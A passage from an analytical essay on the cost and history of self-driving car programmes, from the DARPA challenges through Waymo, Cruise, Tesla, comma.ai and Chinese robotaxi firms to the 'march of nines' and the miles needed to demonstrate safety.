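The 2005 course may also have been easier. In 2004 the leading vehicles met mountain switchbacks within seven miles. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and got harder in stages, with a steep, narrow pass at the end. A vehicle with the same faults would have got further in 2005 than in 2004. But the easier start can't explain why five vehicles drove the whole route, including the pass.

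The third contest, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles in under six hours, obeying the state's traffic law and sharing the roads with other robots and cars driven by professionals. Eleven teams qualified and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize, and Stanford came second. This time DARPA also gave some teams up to $1 million each in advance.

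### Why a small prize drew so much work

The $2 million prize in 2005 attracted 195 applicants. If they had all been equally likely to win, each one's share would have been worth about $10,000, less than the price of the car. DARPA counted more than 1,000 people in the 43 teams that reached the semi-finals and noted that they had given up much of their own time. If each of them put in three months' work, worth $25,000, their labor was worth more than $25 million, not counting lasers and other equipment.

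A prize of this kind gets other people to pay. Universities and sponsors covered the costs, partly for the publicity: the 2004 race led to more than 450 segments on American television within days. The contest was also unusually easy to judge. An outsider with no record in robotics could show that a vehicle worked by getting it across a desert, without first having to win a committee's approval for a proposal.

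David Hall, who ran a company that made loudspeakers, was one such outsider. He entered both desert races and in the process developed a spinning laser scanner that surveyed everything around the car. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used it. The big laboratories might have developed something similar, but DARPA didn't have to guess in advance that a loudspeaker maker was worth funding.

But the prize could be small partly because so much had already been spent. Carnegie Mellon had been building these vehicles for almost twenty years when it entered. The rules kept federal money out of the races, but teams could still use what people had learned from federally funded work, and the rules explicitly allowed publicly funded software that was open to all teams. The $2 million prize probably worked because of the earlier half-billion dollars, though enthusiasts for prizes tend to compare the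 two as rival ways to buy progress. DARPA thought in 2004 that, without the contest, real progress would have needed "substantial new investment".

The races also helped bring in commercial money. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) hoped that its newer contests would encourage private investment as the desert races had.

### Google's first billion

Google began its own project in 2009 and staffed it largely with people from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes on public roads in California without the person on board having to take over. The cars had done this by late 2010. In about 2014 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving work, rode around Palo Alto in one of the cars. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the drive had been perfect and that he had thought the product was very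 close to ready.

Fortune (2016) reported that the cars had covered two million miles on public roads, 90 percent of them on city streets. Dmitri Dolgov, who was in charge of the technology, recalled the 2009 team as a "crazy research project working on a science fiction idea".

Google spent over $1.1 billion on self-driving technology from 2009 to the end of 2015. That averages about $160 million a year, roughly six times DARPA's earlier rate. Google had not disclosed the cost, but a court filing in its lawsuit against Uber accidentally revealed it, and Mark Harris reported it in 2017 in IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*.

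At the end of 2016 the project became a separate company, Waymo, under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017 and began charging passengers there in late 2018, usually with a staff member in the driver's seat. According to *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*, a remote dispatcher watched each of the few rides that had no staff in the car, and a "chase van" followed behind. The news site The Information estimated that Waymo had spent $3.5 billion by then.

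In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. This was the first robotaxi service that ordinary people could use, so it is a natural end to the first stage.

### How long the wait was, and what it cost

The length of the wait depends on which demonstration one finds impressive. Between the end of 2015 and the start of 2020, Waymo's total spending rose from $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion, or about $600 million a year. At that rate it would have reached about $4 billion by October 2020. The table counts only DARPA's research money and spending by Google and Waymo, not adjusted for inflation.

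| Demonstration | Wait until October 2020 | Rough spending in between |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's van, 1986 | 34 years | $4.5 billion |
| Five finishers in the desert, 2005 | 15 years | $4 billion |
| Six finishers among traffic, 2007 | 13 years | $4 billion |
| Google's ten routes, 2010 | 10 years | just under $4 billion |
| Karpathy's perfect ride, about 2014 | 6 years | $3 billion |

The fairest starting point is probably 2010, because Google's cars were already driving in ordinary traffic. Counting from then, it took ten years and nearly $4 billion to produce a small service in wide, dry, sunny suburbs.

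Waymo took another five years to scale up the service. It first took money from outside investors in 2020, and raised about $5.6 billion in 2020 and 2021. Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026) reports that it raised another $5.6 billion in 2024. If it had spent all of that by early 2026, when it raised more, the whole effort since 2009 had cost around $15 billion. The car executives McKinsey surveyed in 2021 thought a robotaxi would cost at most half as much to develop, though Waymo's total includes cars, depots and the losses from running a taxi firm.

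Almost all of the $15 billion came after the first impressive demonstrations. Google probably spent well under $300 million to show that a car could drive itself around California. The rest went toward making the car drive reliably with nobody inside and buying more cars.

### From one suburb to fifteen cities

Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports that the company provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was providing over 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas by February 2026. That month, Waymo announced a $16 billion funding round that valued it at $126 billion.

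Waymo still depends mainly on its parent's money. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that $13 billion of the $16 billion would come from Alphabet, although the announcement names three outside investment firms as the round's leaders.

In October Waymo borrowed for the first time. It set out to raise a little over $3 billion and ended with $5 billion, at an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). Lenders charge that much when they see a real chance of not being repaid. Investors in shares seem more optimistic. *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news item from early December, reports early talks on a sale of employees' shares that would value Waymo at about $140 billion.

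In September Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, its 12th to 14th cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed as the 15th. Tokyo and London, which the company had named in February among its next markets, are now due in 2027. Waymo has 4,000 cars, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027.

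By November the company was giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 18 a day for each car. The regulator's figures for California confirm the growth but suggest it was less steady. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the total for July to September was 3 percent below the previous quarter's, and the cars drove nearly half of their miles with no passenger.

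Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, but includes it in a division called Other Bets, which also sells internet services. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives the division's results for July to September 2026: revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. At half a million rides a week, Waymo provides 6.5 million rides a quarter, so if only half of the division's loss is Waymo's, the company lost nearly $160 on every ride. Much of that money goes to new cities and continuing research, so the loss would probably shrink if Waymo stopped expanding, but nobody outside Alphabet can say by how much.

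### What California ordered in November 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 several of its cars drove into stretches closed for construction, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere. In June it filed a federal recall. The filing described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides at the end of July.

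On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another active construction closure, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in the city. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Accounts often confuse this order with a separate decision by the company. The order covers two permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department's spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones even after the corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

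The order applies only in California, but Waymo chose to suspend paid freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Associated Press story *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) dates that decision to the same day. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues everywhere. California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, but has set no date.

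Waymo can manage without freeways for a while. During the summer pause, its weekly rides in California fell about 9 percent from June's level, then recovered to a record. It is more worrying that this fault happened again within four months of the cars' return to freeways, after Waymo had filed a recall for it and changed the cars.

### Has Waymo solved self-driving?

In late 2025 sceptics made a serious case that it hadn't, and might never. They pointed out that remote staff help the cars in situations the software can't handle, sometimes by drawing a path for them to follow. The cars also keep to areas that Waymo has mapped in great detail, so engineers may have had to tune the system street by street. Waymo had signed deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles, but in August 2025 it ran only about 2,000. The sceptics asked why the company hadn't deployed the technology more widely if it worked.

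Karpathy agreed with much of this. He told Patel that the cars weren't economical and that human helpers had moved to "somewhere where you can't see them". He thought the job would be done when people no longer needed driving licences, and he didn't expect that soon.

A year later, the argument about fleet size has weakened most. The fleet doubled, but the sceptics had expected that because Waymo had announced around 2,000 extra cars. The number of cities also rose from five to fifteen, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that each new place needs years of hand-tuning. Waymo could still be paying for more hand-tuning at once, which would be consistent with its growing losses.

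The point about remote help is still true, but remote help probably isn't what makes the rides so expensive. Hubbard counts 161,824 times in three months that a car in California stopped and got help from remote staff, which is about once every 200 miles, or 1,760 times a day. If each took five minutes, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts, and Waymo would need several times that many people to cover the busy hours. Even a hundred people a day would be a small staff for 51,000 daily rides.

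Waymo's cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the spring and the summer. That lack of improvement should worry Waymo's supporters. Two quarters aren't much of a trend, and the cars were also driving in new areas, where one would expect more trouble. But if the software is steadily getting better at handling problems, this rate is one of the measures that should improve.

Waymo has the stronger case on safety. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had driven 270 million driverless miles by the end of June, with 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that Waymo keeps changing its software, so old miles may not reflect how its cars drive today. He also objects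 to the word "autonomous" because of the staff behind the scenes. These are fair cautions, but the gap is so large that Waymo would still come out ahead after a substantial correction.

Whether all this counts as success depends on what people wanted from the money. If they wanted a car that can earn a fare with nobody at the wheel, Waymo has succeeded, and the sceptics who still call its service a demonstration are wrong. If they wanted a replacement for the human driver, Waymo has barely started. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so in about 45 minutes they drive as many miles as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver up to June. If they wanted their money back, they are still waiting, and the losses are growing.

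## Did the companies that spent more get further?

The companies that spent more did not always get further. Waymo has probably spent the most on driverless taxis and has gone furthest in the United States. But Apple and General Motors each spent about $10 billion and have no taxis on the road, while Pony.ai, a Chinese start-up, has hundreds after spending far less.

Some of the sums in the table are losses from company filings, some are money that investors put in, and two are press estimates.

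| Programme | Years | Money | Approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | 2009 to now | about $15 billion | Laser scanners, radar, cameras, detailed maps | Robotaxis in 15 cities |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 2013 to 2024 | over $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 | Much the same as Waymo | Robotaxis in 2022 and 2023, then closed |
| Apple | 2014 to 2024 | over $10 billion (press estimate) | Changed several times | Cancelled without a product |
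| Argo AI (Ford, Volkswagen) | 2016 to 2022 | $2 billion in cash promised, plus a unit valued at $1.6 billion | Much the same as Waymo | Closed |
| Uber | 2015 to 2020 | about $2.5 billion (press estimate) | Much the same as Waymo | Sold to Aurora |
| Tesla | 2016 to now | no separate figure | Cameras, learning from customers' driving | Robotaxis in seven cities |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | 2013 to now | no separate figure | Much the same as Waymo, in cheaper cars | Robotaxis in Wuhan and other cities |
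| Pony.ai | 2016 to now | about $1.3 billion raised before its 2024 share listing | Much the same as Waymo, in cheaper cars | Robotaxis in four large Chinese cities |
| comma.ai | 2015 to now | $8.1 million raised | Cameras, learning from customers' driving | Driver assistance only |

### What the first driverless ride cost

Total spending overstates what the surviving companies spent on getting their cars to work, because Waymo raised most of its money afterward. A fairer comparison is what each company had spent when it first let the public ride with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had spent about $4 billion by October 2020. Cruise had lost about $4.5 billion, according to GM's annual reports, when it opened driverless rides in San Francisco in early 2022.

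Waymo and Cruise spent similar amounts, but Cruise took much less time. It was a start-up with about 40 employees when GM bought control of it in 2016, and it needed six years of GM's funding, compared with eleven years of Google's funding for Waymo. In June 2022 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, more than a year before Waymo got the same permission.

Cruise's progress is the best evidence in the table that money can speed up the work. It isn't proof, because Cruise started later, when it could hire people whom Google and the universities had trained and buy better chips. But a 40-person start-up probably wouldn't have run driverless taxis in a difficult city by 2022 without a rich owner.

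### Cruise: an accident and a silence

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Carscoops' *GM's Cruise Admits Mistakes As U.S. Govt Probes Dragging Accident*, the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

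Cruise's conduct after the accident did at least as much damage as the accident itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By Cruise's own account, one reason was that its staff had met officials the morning after the accident without telling them that the car had moved forward again. The staff had tried to play them a video of this. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that transmission problems kept officials from seeing the dragging and that nobody mentioned it aloud. According to EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*, the lawyers concluded that Cruise had not hidden the facts on purpose, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

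Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide. GM cut Cruise's 2024 budget by about $1 billion, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, and about a quarter of Cruise's staff lost their jobs. For more than a year, GM's executives insisted they were still committed to Cruise, according to Mathews (2024) in Fortune. On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

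GM (2024) said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the service and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". The finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told investors that GM had also talked to possible outside backers but found no option that served its shareholders, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. Budget cuts had reduced Cruise's losses, but its adjusted loss was still $1.7 billion in 2024, down from $2.7 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*. GM had once planned on $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025. Since 2016 it had taken in less than half of that in total, according to Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

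Cruise's closure is weak evidence that money can't solve self-driving, though sceptics often cite it as proof. When GM gave up on Cruise, Waymo was already selling rides in San Francisco with much the same equipment, so a working method existed. GM also complained about competition, which would not have been a concern if the product couldn't work. The closure does support the narrower claim that self-driving may not be worth what it costs to develop, at least for the company that comes second.

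### Argo: the sceptics' best case

Ford's explanation for closing Argo AI seems to point much more to a missing discovery. In Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), chief executive Jim Farley told analysts that the company no longer expected "a sudden aha moment". He said wide use of level 4 cars would need "significant breakthroughs" and named three: reliable, cheap sensors; software that can run on a small computer without shortening an electric car's range; and neural networks that drive better than people in complex cities. Doug Field, who ran Ford's advanced product development, called the robotaxi "harder than putting a man on the moon".

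Two of Farley's three breakthroughs are about making the technology cheap enough for cars that ordinary people buy, so they have little bearing on whether a taxi can drive itself. Argo had begun running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin that May. The third breakthrough is the real test, and Waymo's safety record suggests that its cars have passed it on ordinary streets in the cities where they operate, though not yet on freeways.

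Ford also had a reason to stress how hard the problem was. It was writing off $2.7 billion, and it is easier to tell shareholders that nobody can do something yet than that a rival is doing it better. (The write-off exceeded the $1 billion Ford had promised Argo because Ford had raised the stake's value in its accounts after Volkswagen joined in 2020.) Farley supported his case with the estimate that "more than $100 billion" had gone into level 4 technology, the same loose figure Chafkin had used a few weeks earlier.

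Ford's finance chief, John Lawler, had better grounds for his forecast about profit. He expected to wait more than five years for a return, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Four years later, Waymo is still losing money.

Argo's owners had also lost patience. Jim Hackett of Ford and Herbert Diess of Volkswagen, the chief executives who made the deal, had left. Ford wanted driver assistance that it could sell soon, and moved several hundred of Argo's engineers to that work. Farley said Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create driverless technology itself. A carmaker that expects to buy the technology later has little reason to pay to develop it now, which is a common problem when the benefits of research spill over to other companies.

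### Did interest rates kill them?

Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. A $10 billion profit ten years away is worth about $6.1 billion now to an investor who wants a 5 percent annual return, and $3.9 billion to one who wants 10 percent. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly, and shares of the self-driving truck developers Aurora, TuSimple and Embark each fell by at least 80 percent, according to a Bloomberg column in the Taipei Times. Argo looked for new investors in that market and found none.

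But interest rates can't fully explain which programmes survived. Uber sold its unit in December 2020, when American rates were close to zero. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024, when rates were higher than on the day Argo closed. High rates seem to have ended the programmes that couldn't show investors a working service, while Waymo, which could, kept going.

### Uber and Apple

Uber's cars were clearly behind Waymo's. In 2015 Uber hired dozens of people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon, and the next year it bought a truck start-up that Levandowski had founded after leaving Google. Waymo sued over stolen trade secrets, and Uber settled. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. That month the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions,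 while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies counted interventions differently, but that alone wouldn't explain a roughly 400-fold gap.

Uber spent about $2.5 billion on self-driving cars, according to The Information. It hired many of the right people, but its cars remained far behind Waymo's. The accident, Uber's losses as a newly listed company and the pandemic then made the unit easy to give up. When Uber sold it to Aurora, it had to invest $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

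In September 2022, Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and was then running Aurora, wrote to colleagues about cutting costs or even selling the company to Apple or Microsoft. Aurora survived, and in 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. If its backers had stopped funding it in 2022, people would probably now cite Aurora as evidence that self-driving doesn't work.

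The closure of Apple's car project is the hardest to blame on impatience or interest rates, because Apple had more cash than almost any other company in the world and kept going for ten years. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion. But Apple kept changing what it was making, from a car with no steering wheel to, eventually, an electric car with ordinary driver assistance, and it never offered rides to the public. In February 2024 it cancelled the project and moved some of the staff to generative AI.

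The Apple case shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee a result. It is weak evidence on whether money helps a company find a solution sooner, because Apple changed its goal every few years and so kept starting over.

Most of these teams also took a similar approach. Argo's founders came from Google and Uber, and Aurora's came from Google, Tesla and Uber. Apart from Apple's, the programmes that shut down all relied on laser scanners and detailed maps, as Google had. Economists who favour parallel approaches want funders to pay for different methods, but a good part of the money here went to several teams using the same one.

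### Tesla: cheap cars, expensive programme

Tesla took a different approach, relying on cameras instead of laser scanners and training its software on recordings from millions of customers' cars. Its supporters see this as proof that the right idea matters more than a big budget.

Tesla's cars are cheap, but its self-driving programme is expensive. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said in 2024 that Tesla would spend around $10 billion on AI that year, counting both the computers that train the software and those inside the cars. In January 2025 the finance chief said Tesla had so far invested about $5 billion in AI equipment. Neither figure separates driving from Tesla's other AI work, such as humanoid robots, so nobody outside the company knows what its self-driving has cost. Tesla could also charge customers thousands of dollars for the unfinished software, which no robotaxi company could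 do.

Tesla's progress was not quick either. In 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. At the end of 2024 he said that ordinary Teslas would run without drivers in 2025, and that robotaxis with no steering wheel would follow in 2026, starting in California and Texas.

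The last set of promises came closest to being kept. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, but with an employee in each car to watch the software. More than a year later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, still described progress there as slow. It then sped up. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the total distance driven without a monitor in the car rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to over a million by 3 September. That day Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel, in Austin. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, reports that regulators opened an investigation the next day into whether it meets safety rules.

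In November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla carries passengers with no employee in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026)). Tesla counts eight because it includes California, where its cars still have a human driver.

Waymo has driven far more miles a week than Tesla, although Musk said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart in which Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, against Waymo's 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring. Across all cities, Tesla's best week came to 558,000 miles, while Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week.

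On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million autonomous miles, without specifying whether the total includes miles with a monitor on board. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, also notes this omission and puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. Even if Tesla had matched its 558,000-mile week every week from early September to mid-October, it would have had only about 4.6 million driverless miles by then. To reach ten million by December, it would have had to average about 840,000 a week after that, 50% more than its previous best. That's possible for a service growing this fast, but it is just as likely that the total includes supervised miles.

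Tesla has a driverless service, which it launched some years after Waymo. Its approach may prove cheaper to expand than Waymo's, but nobody can say whether it is as safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, and Tesla's service has driven at most an eighth of that.

### comma.ai: the right idea for $8 million

George Hotz's company, comma.ai, is a purer test of the cheap approach. Hotz, who became famous at 17 for unlocking the iPhone, founded it in 2015. In 2016 he cancelled its first product, a $999 kit for existing cars, after the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to him with questions. He then published the software for anyone to use.

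About a year later he had a dozen staff in a San Francisco house and $3.1 million, and he told an interviewer, in Reason's *Super Hacker George Hotz*, how he expected to win. Waymo's engineers, he said, sat in a room writing rules for stop signs. Comma would collect recordings from thousands of drivers and train a neural network to do what people do. He made several predictions:

- Google would reach level 4 before comma did.
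- Google would lose anyway, because there was no market for a $100,000 system.
- Solving the whole problem would take at least another three years.
- On some stretches of highway, drivers could stop watching the road in perhaps two years.
- "Most self-driving cars in the world, in five years, will be Comma.ai."

The first prediction came true, but the last was wrong, and so were the dates. By 2022, when the five years ran out, Hotz had stepped back from running Comma.ai, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). The company had still raised only $8.1 million when Reason profiled him again in *George Hotz*.

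The company now sells a device called the comma four for $999, the same price as the kit Hotz cancelled in 2016. It attaches to the windscreen and works with more than 350 car models. It steers, brakes and accelerates within a lane, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The industry calls this level 2, the same level Hotz described in the interview.

comma.ai is a success on its own terms, and few companies in this industry have done so much with so little money. More than 30,000 cars use its devices, and they have covered over 400 million miles, more than Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. But the cars using comma.ai's devices had a human ready to take over, which is an important difference. In September 2026 the road-safety regulator opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars running the company's software hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane.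 The crashes killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). At least one of the cars in the fatal crashes seems to have been running a version that outsiders had modified.

Hotz may well have been right about the method. Comma.ai's software was steering with a single trained network, without first picking out lane lines or other cars, while most rivals still relied on separate parts. But having a good idea early was not enough, because the company lacked the large computers, test fleets, remote staff and years of checking needed to put it into practice.

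He wrongly assumed that laser scanners would stay expensive. Baidu said in 2024 that its newest robotaxi, scanners included, cost under $30,000 to make. The approach became cheap largely because Chinese suppliers drove down the price of the parts.

Musk also underestimated the job. In 2015 he said that Hotz was underestimating it, and that it would take "thousands of people for two years" rather than one man three months. Tesla has had thousands of people, but they took about ten years.

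### Did the Chinese companies pay less?

Pony.ai's losses suggest that latecomers can do the same work for much less money. James Peng and Tiancheng Lou, two engineers from Baidu, founded the company in 2016. Lou had earlier worked on Google's self-driving project. Pony.ai lost about $125 million in 2023, according to its share prospectus, while Cruise lost more than twenty times as much that year.

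Some of that difference has causes other than learning from others. Engineers and cars cost less in China. Cruise was also paying to develop a custom van without a steering wheel, which GM later scrapped. Chinese city governments wanted robotaxis and set aside districts for them. Suppose all this made Pony.ai's work four times cheaper, which is a generous guess. Without these advantages, it would still have spent only a fifth as much as Cruise on a similar task.

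Knowledge that others had paid for probably explains part of the remainder. By 2016, Google had shown that laser scanners and detailed maps could get a car through traffic. A new company could skip the approaches that had failed and, in Lou's case, hire someone who had seen the work from the inside.

Baidu, China's largest search company, is a poorer example of a latecomer because it began work in 2013, only four years after Google. It opened paid driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022 and reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, not far behind Waymo's pace that year. Baidu doesn't publish what Apollo Go, its robotaxi service, costs, so its example can't show whether starting later is cheaper.

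The companies that followed Waymo saved much less time than money. Waymo took eleven years from its founding to carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Cruise and Baidu took about nine years and Pony.ai about seven. The four efforts started over a span of seven years, but their services all opened between 2020 and 2023.

The dates would bunch like this if every programme had been waiting for the same missing input, such as better chips or neural networks, and could use it as soon as it arrived. They would also bunch if regulators began issuing permits in those years, or if the later companies copied the earlier ones as fast as they could. Budgets differed by a factor of four or more and explain the dates poorly. Tesla does not fit the pattern, since it had money and new chips as early as any other company and still opened years later, but it had also given up the sensors that the others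 relied on.

### Nine cases that affect each other

With so few programmes, a single accident can change the result of the comparison. If the driver in San Francisco had braked in time, GM might still be running Cruise, and the table might show two American programmes that spent $10 billion or more and succeeded.

Spending can help a company succeed, but companies also raise more money once they have succeeded. Waymo could raise $16 billion this year because its service already worked. A ranking of the companies by total spending today would therefore put the winner near the top even if the money had not helped it win.

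The budgets cover different things. GM's losses include the cost of running taxis, Apple's estimate includes designing a car, and Argo's total includes a German research unit that Volkswagen valued itself. These differences are too small to account for a tenfold gap, like the one between Cruise and Pony.ai, but they make a comparison between Uber and Argo unreliable.

The programmes also influenced one another, which they would not do in a controlled experiment. They hired one another's engineers and read one another's results. When one pulled ahead, others gave up, as GM did. Some of the closures therefore resulted from Waymo's success and are not independent evidence of how hard the problem is.

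## Why did the last steps to reliable driving take so long?

Every company that now runs driverless taxis had cars that drove well years before it removed the driver. Much of the delay came from rare situations, which engineers call the long tail. A human driver may never meet a particular kind, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet meets one almost every day.

Early one Sunday in July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street, swerved into the opposite lane and ran into a Waymo car, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes another crash, in which a pickup truck went out of control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

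A taxi that handles 99 percent of situations correctly will still make mistakes almost every day. If it meets one awkward situation per mile, and one mistake in a hundred hurts somebody, it will injure someone about every 10,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so the taxi would be about 26 times as dangerous.

### The march of nines

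Engineers count reliability in nines. Each added nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, cuts the failure rate tenfold. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called the years after a good demonstration a "march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

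Karpathy was speaking from experience and didn't say exactly what he was counting, but a simple model of the long tail leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are 100 kinds of odd event that each happen once in 100,000 miles, another 100 that each happen once in a million miles, another 100 that each happen once in ten million, and so on. The car fails at each kind until engineers have seen it and fixed the problem.

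At first this car fails about once every 900 miles. After engineers fix the first hundred kinds of failure, it fails once every 9,000 miles, and after the second hundred, once every 90,000. Every hundred fixes makes failures ten times rarer, which adds one nine to the car's reliability, so if each fix costs the same, each nine does too.

Suppose each tenfold cut in the failure rate costs $1 billion. Going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000 prevents 900 failures in every million miles of driving. The next billion dollars prevents 90, and the billion after that nine.

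The engineers also have to wait longer to see what needs fixing. Their test cars have to drive about 300,000 miles to encounter 95 of the first hundred kinds of problem, 3 million miles for 95 of the second hundred, 30 million for the third and 300 million for the fourth.

How long that takes depends on the fleet. Waymo's driverless total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 557,000 miles a day. That is about 140 miles a day for each of its present 4,000 cars. The fleet was probably smaller in the spring, so 150 miles a day per car is a reasonable round estimate.

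| Miles between failures | 100 cars see a failure every | 4,000 cars see a failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 16 hours | 24 minutes |
| 100,000 | 7 days | 4 hours |
| 1 million | 67 days | 40 hours |
| 10 million | 1.8 years | 17 days |
| 100 million | 18 years | 5.5 months |

A hundred test cars produce plenty of failures to learn from while the car still fails often. Once it fails only once in a million miles, they produce about five a year. A fleet forty times larger would produce about 200 a year, but once the failure rate had also fallen by a factor of forty, or about 1.6 nines of reliability, the engineers would be back to about five.

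Karpathy's account is fairly good news for anyone with a large budget, although it is usually quoted as a warning against optimism. If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, a company can buy nines at a fixed price, provided its engineers have failures to study. Chip companies, by contrast, needed 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace of improvement. But each nine will cost more than the last if the rarer groups of events contain more kinds of event than the common ones, and nobody outside the companies can check whether they do.

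### 275 million miles without a death

A company also has to show that its cars are safe, and deaths are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles it would take in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report.

Suppose the cars cause *r* deaths per mile on average. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than *r*, the fleet has to drive so far that cars with that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

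e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r*

The top of that fraction is about 3. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *n* is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

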